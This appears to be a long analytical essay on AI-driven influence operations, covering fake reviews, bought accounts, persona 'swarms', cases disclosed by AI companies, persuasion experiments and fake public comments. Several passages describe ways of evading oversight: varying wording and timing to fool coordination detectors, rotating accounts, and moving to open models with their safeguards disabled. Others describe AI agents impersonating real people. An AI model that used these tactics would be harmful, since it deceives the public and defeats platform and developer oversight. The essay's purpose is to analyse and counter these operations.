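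*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* found a much larger loss in an experiment where 10,000 people in the UK each chose one of five equally priced products on a site that resembled Amazon. Fake reviews made them more likely to pick a worse product, and the loss came to 12 cents per dollar spent, according to Gandhi and colleagues. Because the prices were fixed, honest sellers could not win customers back with a discount, as they do in the market model.

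Shoppers in the Amazon study knew roughly how common fake reviews were, but they were poor at telling which products had them. They therefore discount honest sellers' good ratings too, which hurts those sellers. In the model, this suspicion does shoppers little harm overall, because sellers who cannot stand out by their ratings compete on price.

Amazon's incentive to remove fake reviews is less clear. The 2024 draft estimated that the company would lose a little revenue by removing them all. A later version by Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but still finds that platforms have limited incentives to police them.

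Language models make it harder to spot a fake from its wording. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that people told real reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8% accuracy, about as well as by guessing. Language models did no better. People were too suspicious of praise and more easily fooled by fake complaints, which is useful to anyone who wants to damage a competitor. Researchers at DoubleVerify, which sells fraud detection, told Fortune (2024) that they had found tens of thousands of AI-generated reviews promoting malicious apps.

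Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need to verify that the reviewer bought the product, which would at least require a purchase for each fake review. But Retail TouchPoints reported that many of the AI-written reviews in a 2025 study of Amazon already carried the "verified purchase" label. Some may have come from sellers who arranged the purchases, and others from real customers who used a chatbot to write up their opinions.

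That ambiguity affects every estimate of how common fake reviews are. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) covers nearly 30,000 reviews from best-selling product categories, analysed by Spero's company, Pangram, which sells software that detects AI-written text. The 3% figure includes honest reviews that customers wrote with AI and leaves out fake ones that people wrote themselves.

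The 3% figure also depends on how accurate the software is. If a detector wrongly flagged one human review in a hundred, about a third of that 3% would be human-written. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, built a detector that was almost perfect on reviews like those it was trained on, but did worse on other texts. A high score in a developer's own test therefore isn't enough to show how well a detector works on Amazon.

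A 2023 UK government study, cited by Meng and colleagues, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake. It counted a review as fake if it did not reflect a genuine experience and aimed to mislead, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The government does not sell fake-review detection, and its definition is closer to what shoppers want to know, but the estimate is now three years old.

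Platforms publish their own figures on the fake reviews they catch. Trustpilot removed about 4.5 million reviews in 2024, or 7% of the total, and Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million suspected fakes, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). A rise in these figures could mean more fraud or better enforcement, and the figures leave out undetected fakes. A US federal rule has banned fake reviews since October 2024, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*

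### Accounts with a history

New accounts were already cheap before language models could write convincing posts. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who bought 2,290 YouTube accounts for $251.90, or 11 cents each. But a new account has no followers or history, so a suspicious reader can dismiss it after a glance at the profile.

Accounts with an audience cost far more than blank ones. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) examined 38,253 accounts for sale between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 for Facebook, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. For $298, a buyer could get more than 30,000 of the blank accounts in the NATO centre's test.

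Part of that price is for the followers, who are commercially valuable even to an honest buyer. Sellers may also ask for more than buyers pay, and some of the followers may be fake. The low prices for Facebook and X suggest that established accounts are not expensive everywhere, but on several platforms one costs hundreds or thousands of times as much as everything else an operator needs.

An operator could instead open an account for a few cents and have software build up its history. The text for a year of daily posts would cost a few dollars at most, but the account would have to survive the year. If Facebook removed 39% of an operator's fake accounts every five weeks, only about one in 170 would remain after a year, compared with about two thirds at TikTok's rate of 4%. Those rates come from accounts that sold engagement in bulk, and accounts that behave more like ordinary users would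 probably last longer.

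## Networks of invented people run by AI agents

An operator with a thousand accounts needs a believable persona for each one. The Internet Research Agency hired staff to run its personas. In a January 2026 article in the journal Science, Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI agents could run all of them instead. They call such a network a malicious AI swarm. One operator sets the goal, and the agents pursue it while posing as people with no connection to one another.

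In a swarm, each agent plays an invented persona and has a memory, so "Carol", the retired nurse, could ask in May about the hip operation that another commenter mentioned in March. The agents word their posts differently and post at different times, because software for detecting coordinated accounts mostly looks for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. The operator can change the message across thousands of personas at once, and each persona words it differently. The swarm can also test two versions of a message on different people, keep the one that gets a bigger response, and repeat this all day. It can work out who follows whom, join a community that seems receptive, and stay there for months while it slowly shifts the discussion.

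Most of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call swarms "an imminent development" and expect people to keep steering them in the near term. The events they report so far are more limited. Fake AI-generated videos appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, and invented news outlets now take part in debates on subjects such as climate policy. They note that a swarm cannot improve without feedback it can measure. Likes and replies are easy to count, but someone who changes their mind about a candidate usually leaves no trace, so a swarm might become very good at getting attention without becoming any better at persuading.

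### Why false agreement misleads

Schroeder and colleagues expect synthetic consensus to be the immediate harm. A simple calculation shows how much it can mislead someone who assumes the speakers are independent.

Suppose a town is arguing about whether a factory has polluted the river, and a newcomer thinks both answers equally likely. Ten residents say that it has. If each of them reached that view independently, and each is right 60% of the time, the odds that the river is polluted rise to

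(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1.

If one person who is right 60% of the time runs all ten accounts, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, the same as if a single resident had spoken. If that person would blame the factory whether or not it was at fault, the comments aren't evidence either way and the odds stay even. But the newcomer sees the same ten comments in each case.

Real residents are never fully independent, since they read the same newspaper and talk to each other, so 58 to 1 is too high even for ten honest comments. Fake comments make residents even less independent, because someone who has read them may sincerely repeat the claim to a neighbour, who then hears it from a real person. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the influence could spread to people two or three steps removed from anyone who met the fake accounts, in which case deleting the accounts would not undo all of it.

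The calculation shows how much people could be misled, but only experiments can show how much apparent agreement really changes minds. The calculation also assumes that people see the comments, and many of the operations discovered so far have had trouble reaching an audience.

A swarm could also do damage without convincing anyone. Thousands of personas could abuse a journalist or dissident until the target withdrew from public life, and the abuse would look like spontaneous outrage. The personas' posts could also end up in the training text of later language models, which might then repeat claims from them.

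### What operators have built

Several operations already have some of the features of a swarm. The best example of an agent with a memory is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes nine influence operations that used its language model, Claude. Anthropic linked one of them to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style, and hold political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI agent was writing to them. The agent stored long-term memory files, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session.

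Another operator, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and gave Claude a file of standing instructions that applied across hundreds of sessions. In both cases, much of the stored material was the operator's own aims and rules, such as lists of approved sources and forbidden words. Such material keeps a campaign consistent, but it doesn't give each fake influencer a remembered life history.

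Operators also vary their wording less than they could. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake commenters on X promoted them. The agency often rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. But its sites also published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic recognised as a sign of coordination.

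There is less evidence of agents that learn from reactions. A platform that an Istanbul company sold for use in Malaysian politics managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and counted the likes and views they produced. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The like and view counts measure the activity of the operator's own accounts, so a system could learn nothing from them about Malaysian voters.

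Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) describe something closer to a full swarm in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*. Their sources, many of them unnamed US officials, said that Iranian and Chinese state-backed groups and two Israeli companies had built agents on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. The sources called the campaigns crude, but according to the officials, this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence operation.

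The Iranian campaign in the article is probably the one that Meta removed in August 2026. In both descriptions, the accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted anti-Republican memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and had almost 80,000 followers. But Meta's description is less dramatic than the article's. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, the company removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, and said the operators had used AI to make some of the content. A small team could run 35 accounts by hand, so this case is weak evidence that AI agents can run large networks of invented people.

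About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram meme pages. That count does not show how many people the network persuaded, since some followers probably just liked the memes and others may have been fake accounts. Meta rated the network's reach as "moderate" and told Axios that engagement was "meaningful but limited", which is more than most state-backed campaigns achieve. The operators also asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate on content, but none did.

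One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. A US security official told the Times that its agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on the coming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. But IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company was doing defensive research on DeepSeek, a Chinese open model, to learn how others could misuse it (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). He said the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked, and the agents' comments did little to boost engagement.

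Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but also with an attempt to inflame the argument. Either way, real voters were reading comments from invented people shortly before an election. If Sellek's figures are right, getting working accounts was still the main constraint. Nine in ten failed, so the operator needed about ten accounts for each one that worked.

Anthropic has tested how much of an influence campaign a model can run by itself. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, Mythos Preview, an earlier model, needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage personas and networks effectively on its own. With its safety training in place, the model refused the tasks from the start. Newer models may well be more capable.

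### How far the messages travelled

Investigators commonly grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. The scale's six categories describe how far content spreads beyond where the operator posted it.

| Category | How far the content spread | Operations with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Chinese campaigns about data centres and tariffs (June 2026) |
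| Two | Several platforms without real audiences, or a real audience on one | The French agency's news sites; the Malaysian platform |
| Three | Real audiences on several platforms | A Russian campaign for an invented institute (August 2026) |
| Four | Mainstream media | Iranian operators posing as journalists (October 2026) |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | A Russian operation in Latin America (October 2026) |
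| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None of these |

Low ratings are normal for influence operations. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 rated above a Two.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two typical Chinese campaigns. In one, operators who probably worked for a private company that served Chinese provincial governments asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans shared them on X, often next to links to real news stories. The other campaign attacked US tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no engagement.

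Many Americans do worry about data centres and electricity prices, so the deception was about who was speaking and how many of them there were. X claims to have found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which only 200 had posted about data centres. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if people thought opposition to them came from abroad, but its own finding that the campaign reached almost nobody is evidence against that idea.

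In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Its website published a "sovereignty index" that was flattering to Russia, and listed famous scholars as experts. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reported that at least three of the people listed had worked for the Council, and that none of these had heard of the institute. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

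ChatGPT had written none of the articles. The institute looked credible because of work that real scholars had written for somebody else. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the articles. Most posts got few views, but related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed the two highest-rated cases in October. The Russian case centred on an invented woman called Mia Clark, whom the operators presented as the head of the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited local people who did research for it in good faith. Much of what the centre published appeared to be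 these recruits' original work.

The operators also spread fake recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes one in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. Media organisations and officials in the region published other fact-checks and denials, apparently in response to the operation, and these contributed to its rating of Five.

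The recording about the water supply needed only one voice and no invented supporters, probably because people who think they are about to lose their water have a good reason to warn others. The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists, rather than a crowd of supporters, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic supplied a local radio station with propaganda every day. This was the only one of Anthropic's nine cases to be rated a Four. All three operations reached people through outlets or officials that already had an audience. Networks of fake commenters were mostly rated One or Two.

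However, the ratings describe where content appeared, not how many people believed it. Johnson notes that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions, but they still earned a Four. A government denial can raise the rating even if it stops people from believing the rumour. An operator may also be able to buy a high rating. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gave a Four to an earlier Chinese operation for articles in Latin American media, although the operators may have paid for at least some of them.

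Investigators can also be wrong about the facts behind a rating. OpenAI first put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with other organisations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) later reported that those partnerships looked fictional and that the operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers. OpenAI and Anthropic also apply the categories slightly differently. Anthropic put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI's definition of Category Three requires some sign of a wider audience.

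### Paperwork and staff management

In several of these operations, the operators used AI mostly for office work. The Russians behind the Social Research Center used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content. The reports are useful evidence of the operators' aims but weaker evidence of their results, because people reporting to a boss have a reason to exaggerate.

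The Chinese operators in the data centre campaign also had ChatGPT polish work reports, tidy lists of usernames and write code to automate their accounts. The operator in the Central African Republic kept human writers and used Claude to supervise them, a task earlier organisers had found difficult. Claude wrote job descriptions and employment contracts, scored articles by the station's staff and recommended whom to dismiss.

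This kind of help can make an operation cheaper or better run without creating any synthetic personas. Meta says it now finds AI in virtually every influence network it removes, but that could mean anything from an agent running 1,000 accounts to an employee using a chatbot to correct a memo.

### Fewer posts on X

Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* found that Russian- and Chinese-linked accounts on X cut their posts by half between 2024 and 2026, even though text had become almost free to produce. Their original posts did not become significantly longer either. This suggests that writing was not the main thing holding operators back. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. Operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns and were not widely using agents to create new ones.

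Two Six suggests that the operators may lack the skill to use agents in this way, or that X may be good at blocking them. New accounts on X are cheap but often short-lived, so one that has survived for years may be worth more to an operator than a large batch of new ones.

Two Six, a US government contractor, has a commercial interest in the threat it studies. The claim that operators have become more sophisticated might help its sales, but a fall in the number of posts would not.

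The count also depends on how accurately Two Six's models detect inauthentic accounts. VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* reports an average precision of 86% (the share of flagged accounts that are inauthentic) and an average recall of 83% (the share of inauthentic accounts that the models flag). If the models flagged 10,000 accounts, about 8,600 would be inauthentic, out of a true total of about 10,400. The wrongly flagged accounts and the missed ones nearly cancel out, so the totals could be roughly right even though many individual judgements are wrong.

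A bigger problem is that Two Six looked only for persistent accounts that openly favoured Russia or China. It excluded accounts that are used once and abandoned, and those that avoid mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. An invented American who complains only about electricity bills would not count. These exclusions may help explain why X's figure of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts is about 18 times the highest number that Two Six found for China. Two Six could also have missed a well-made swarm, whose personas would talk mostly about local news and their gardens. Its results are good evidence that the known, openly partisan networks on X have not grown enormously, but they provide little evidence about well-disguised networks or other platforms.

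### What account bans miss

When an operator uses ChatGPT or Claude, every request goes to the AI company's computers. The company can look for suspicious patterns, connect related accounts and close them. An operator can instead download an open model and run it on private hardware, so the developer receives no requests and has no account to close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes this point in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article. The operator can also disable the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and the US officials said this had happened in most of the agent campaigns.

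Bans still cause operators some trouble. The person behind the Bangladeshi operation, apparently working alone, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that the company had seen operators move to open models when its safeguards or bans became too inconvenient. Musser's cost estimates had suggested that switching would cost them little.

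Some operators who could switch to open models have not. OpenAI had reported in February 2026 that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasised Chinese open models run on local machines, yet the operators in the June cases used ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. OpenAI could not determine why. They may have found it better or more convenient. As long as some operators use commercial services, the companies that run those services can learn from them and warn each other. Anthropic found a Kenyan astroturfing campaign, which produced tweets in batches of 50, after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender.

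Social media platforms can act against these networks whichever model an operator uses, because the posts have to appear on their sites. Outsiders can investigate there too. *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (Schneier, 2025) relays the findings of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, about more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to revolt. Citizen Lab thinks Israel was probably behind them. The network dates from 2023, but nearly all of its activity took place from January 2025 onward, and some of it seemed timed to match Israeli military strikes that June.

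AI companies and platforms each see only part of an operation. Anthropic can watch an operator plan a campaign and write the posts, but it relies on others to learn what happens after the posts are published. A platform sees the posts and the accounts, but usually cannot tell which model wrote them. An operation that runs its model on private hardware and avoids obvious coordination could go undetected by both.

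The known cases are therefore a biased sample. Suppose there are 100 clumsy operations and 100 skilled ones, and investigators find half of the clumsy ones but only 5% of the skilled. They will know of 55 operations, of which only five (9%) are skilled, although the true share is 50%. Early bans also bias the sample towards failure. Anthropic stopped several of the nine operations it identified before they could build an audience, so their low ratings do not show what they would have achieved if left alone.

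Other biases make impressive operations more likely to become known. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse. Investigators are also more likely to notice an operation that wins followers or provokes a government denial than one that nobody reads. Nobody knows which biases are stronger, so the failure rate among known operations is a poor estimate of the rate among all operations.

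## Whether tailored messages and apparent agreement change minds

A reader may find an invented person's comment convincing, or may count it as one more person who holds that view. One account is enough to make a convincing argument, but creating the appearance of agreement takes several accounts, or one whose posts many others seem to like.

### How far a conversation moves people

In the largest experiment on persuasion by argument, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 UK adults to chat with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had no such conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions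 by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, though nearly 30% of the factual claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on about 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. A co-author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* gave the second figure as 2.3 points. In Canada and Poland, voters moved about 10 points towards the candidate they had opposed.

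Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means full support for Harris still prefers Trump, so a gain in points may not change a vote. The chats seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Still, the shift among Trump voters was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

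Much of the effect fades. About a third of it remained after a month in the American experiment, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and 36% to 42% in the British one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their participants chatted with either newer models or human persuaders, including champion debaters who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The models moved opinions by about 14 points and the debaters by 8.3. Among the people who answered a second survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

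The models won mainly by writing more. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they did about as well as debaters who had received extra coaching, and participants found them more human-like. An operator who wants "Carol" to pass for a retired nurse would have to accept similar limits and lose the models' advantage over a skilled person. But thousands of personas that argue as well as champion debaters would still be useful to the operator.

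All of these participants had agreed to take part and were paid, which makes their chats very different from an unsolicited post. The 2025 participants also knew they were talking to an AI, but that probably matters less than it seems, because the 2026 experiment did not tell people what their partner was and found effects at least as large. Attention probably matters more, since the 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, while people may look at a stranger's post for two seconds.

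In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word message instead of chatting. Chatting was 41% to 52% more persuasive, which implies that the message moved opinions by about seven points. But these people were paid to read it. If only one in 100 people who come across an equally persuasive post read it, the average shift among everyone who comes across it would be 0.07 points.

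### What personalisation adds

Tailoring the argument to the person made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

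An earlier study, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), was more favourable to tailoring. Participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. But people can rate a message as persuasive because they already agree with it.

Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same message, and researchers dispute whether they do, according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. If the same argument works best on both a retired nurse and a student, tailoring it to each of them won't make it more persuasive.

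Participants in persuasion experiments are paid to read whatever appears, so these experiments leave out the stage at which personalisation probably helps most, when the recipient decides whether a message is worth opening. This may explain why the effect was small here, while personalised emails in the German phishing experiment got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones. An operator could use each person's profile to start a conversation, then make the same argument to everyone.

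### The undisclosed test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted a more realistic setting, so they experimented on users of r/ChangeMyView without telling them they were in a study. On this Reddit forum, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders awards a "delta" to the person whose argument prompted the change.

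From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran accounts that posted AI-written replies without saying so. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it went online. The team randomly assigned each post to receive one of three versions of the reply. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalised version, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the author's earlier posts. The third version used a model trained on comments that had won deltas, to match the forum's style.

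The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder, or about one for every 13 comments. The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers 478 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts replied to, leaving out those that had since disappeared from the forum. Among those 478 posts, 18% of personalised replies received a delta, as did 17% of generic replies and 9% of those in the forum's style. The rate for human users was 3%. The rates for personalised and generic replies are too close to show any benefit from personalisation.

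The comparison with human users is uneven because each AI reply had won a tournament of 16 before anyone saw it, while the human rate covers everyone who replied, including people who wrote a quick sentence. The AI's lead over the forum's most successful users was smaller, but the generic version still had a higher success rate than about 96% of them. Leaving out more than half the posts could also have inflated the AI's rates, if people who delete their posts are less likely to award deltas.

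A delta is also a weak measure of a changed mind, because it can simply acknowledge a good counterargument, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. The posters had asked for counterarguments, and people who invite disagreement may be easier to persuade than people who don't.

Invented identities make the result even harder to interpret. The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Some posters may have awarded a delta because of a personal experience that never happened. The three versions did not separate such stories from plain argument, so the results cannot show how much the false identities contributed. The test also provides little evidence about synthetic consensus,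 because the accounts were meant to win arguments, not to look like a majority.

When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people without their consent.

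The university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch later reported that the recommendations were not binding and that the researchers did not follow them. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers then said they would not publish the results and had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to be able to check the draft's figures.

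### When many people seem to agree

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how apparent agreement affects people's answers. He asked people to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after actors had given the same wrong answer. With one actor, people hardly ever went along. With three, they gave the wrong answer about a third of the time, and adding more actors made little further difference. If one actor gave the right answer, people conformed much less. This suggests that a small group can be as effective as a large one if nobody disagrees. But some of Asch's participants went along in public without believing the answer, and people in the same room exert more pressure than a list of usernames.

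Likes can also attract more likes. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single upvote as soon as they appeared. The upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect because other users corrected them. A purchased like could therefore bring in real ones, but the experiment did not measure whether readers came to share the view in the comment.

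He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated discussions in which 200 AI agents played ordinary Reddit users, with starting opinions based on real users' histories, and another 80 argued against the majority. After 50 rounds, 35% of the simulated users opposed capitalism, compared with 2% in a run without the 80 agents. Opposition to abortion rose from 7.5% to 20%, while opposition to feminism barely changed. In the abortion debate, using only 20 opposing agents had no detectable effect. When all 80 left after ten rounds, opinion mostly returned to where it would have been without them, but when they left after 30, some of the change lasted.

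This is weaker evidence than an experiment with people. A model playing a Reddit user responds to whatever posts the researchers show it, while a real user skips most posts and may close the app. The model also has no friends, job or years of habit that would make its opinion harder to change. The simulated users adopted their assigned starting opinions only roughly, scoring 0.68 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well they did so.

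The simulation's results on the number of agents are also hard to reconcile. Twenty agents among 200 users had no effect, but a single agent among 50 raised opposition to abortion from 10% to 43% when everyone could see its posts. If real people behaved similarly, an operator would gain more from making posts visible to more people than from adding accounts.

### Whether attention is the real limit

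*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay by Ben Tappin, argues that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Suppose a post reaches 1,000 people and persuades two of them. If a language model made the post twice as persuasive, it would persuade four people, whereas the original wording would persuade 200 if it reached 100,000 people.

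Language models make text cheaper to write, but campaigns still have to pay to reach voters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, including the cost of reaching the voter, persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods. That saving of about a quarter to a half is far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing. The estimate also assumes that a campaign can get enough people to talk to a chatbot, which the paper considers difficult at present.

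In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and three other political scientists expect most people to keep consuming little political news, however much of it AI produces. The low reach of most known influence operations fits this view. Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to make more difference to operators with few resources, who previously could not produce much content.

Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. According to Vargiu and Nai, opinions moved by more than ten points, compared with two or three in the presidential race. Most people had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump. The result suggests that opinions on obscure questions are easier to move. It doesn't suggest that a campaign could get voters to listen, because the participants were paid for their attention.

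In some local decisions, an operator may not need to persuade the public. Suppose 15 residents comment on a proposed parking scheme, nine against and six in favour. Four supportive comments from synthetic personas would make the count 10 to 9 in favour. The council has to read the comments, so the operator does not have to compete for attention, and a councillor who simply counts them will wrongly conclude that most of the residents who commented support the scheme, even without finding any comment convincing.

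## Letters to officials and comments on proposed rules

Federal agencies in the United States are supposed to consider the substance of public comments, not just count them. Before an agency adopts most kinds of regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to announce the proposal and let the public send in "data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider the relevant points and explain its decision. If somebody challenges the rule in court, the agency must show that it responded to any comment that raised a significant issue. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, sets out these duties.

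A single letter that exposes an error in a cost estimate can therefore oblige an agency to respond, while 100,000 letters that only state opposition add little. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine both used to handle public comments as federal officials. In a statement attached to the ACUS recommendation, ACUS senior fellow Randolph May endorsed a colleague's warning against the "widespread but mistaken public belief" that rulemaking is a plebiscite.

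But reporters still cite the number of letters and comments as a measure of public interest, and legislators and local boards can give it whatever weight they like. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that politicians have long treated letters as a sign of how much people care about an issue, because letters took effort to write.

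The harm a fake comment does depends on what the official wanted from it. A sound legal argument is just as sound if a machine wrote it or the sender used a false name. A false name matters more when the comment describes an experience, such as losing health insurance, because the agency may treat that as evidence. The number of separate people the comments represent matters most to an official who wants to gauge public opinion.

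### The 2017 net neutrality comments

The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, and the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million were fake, Fortune reported. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 7.7 million of the fake comments to a college student who supported net neutrality, almost as many as came from the broadband industry's campaign.

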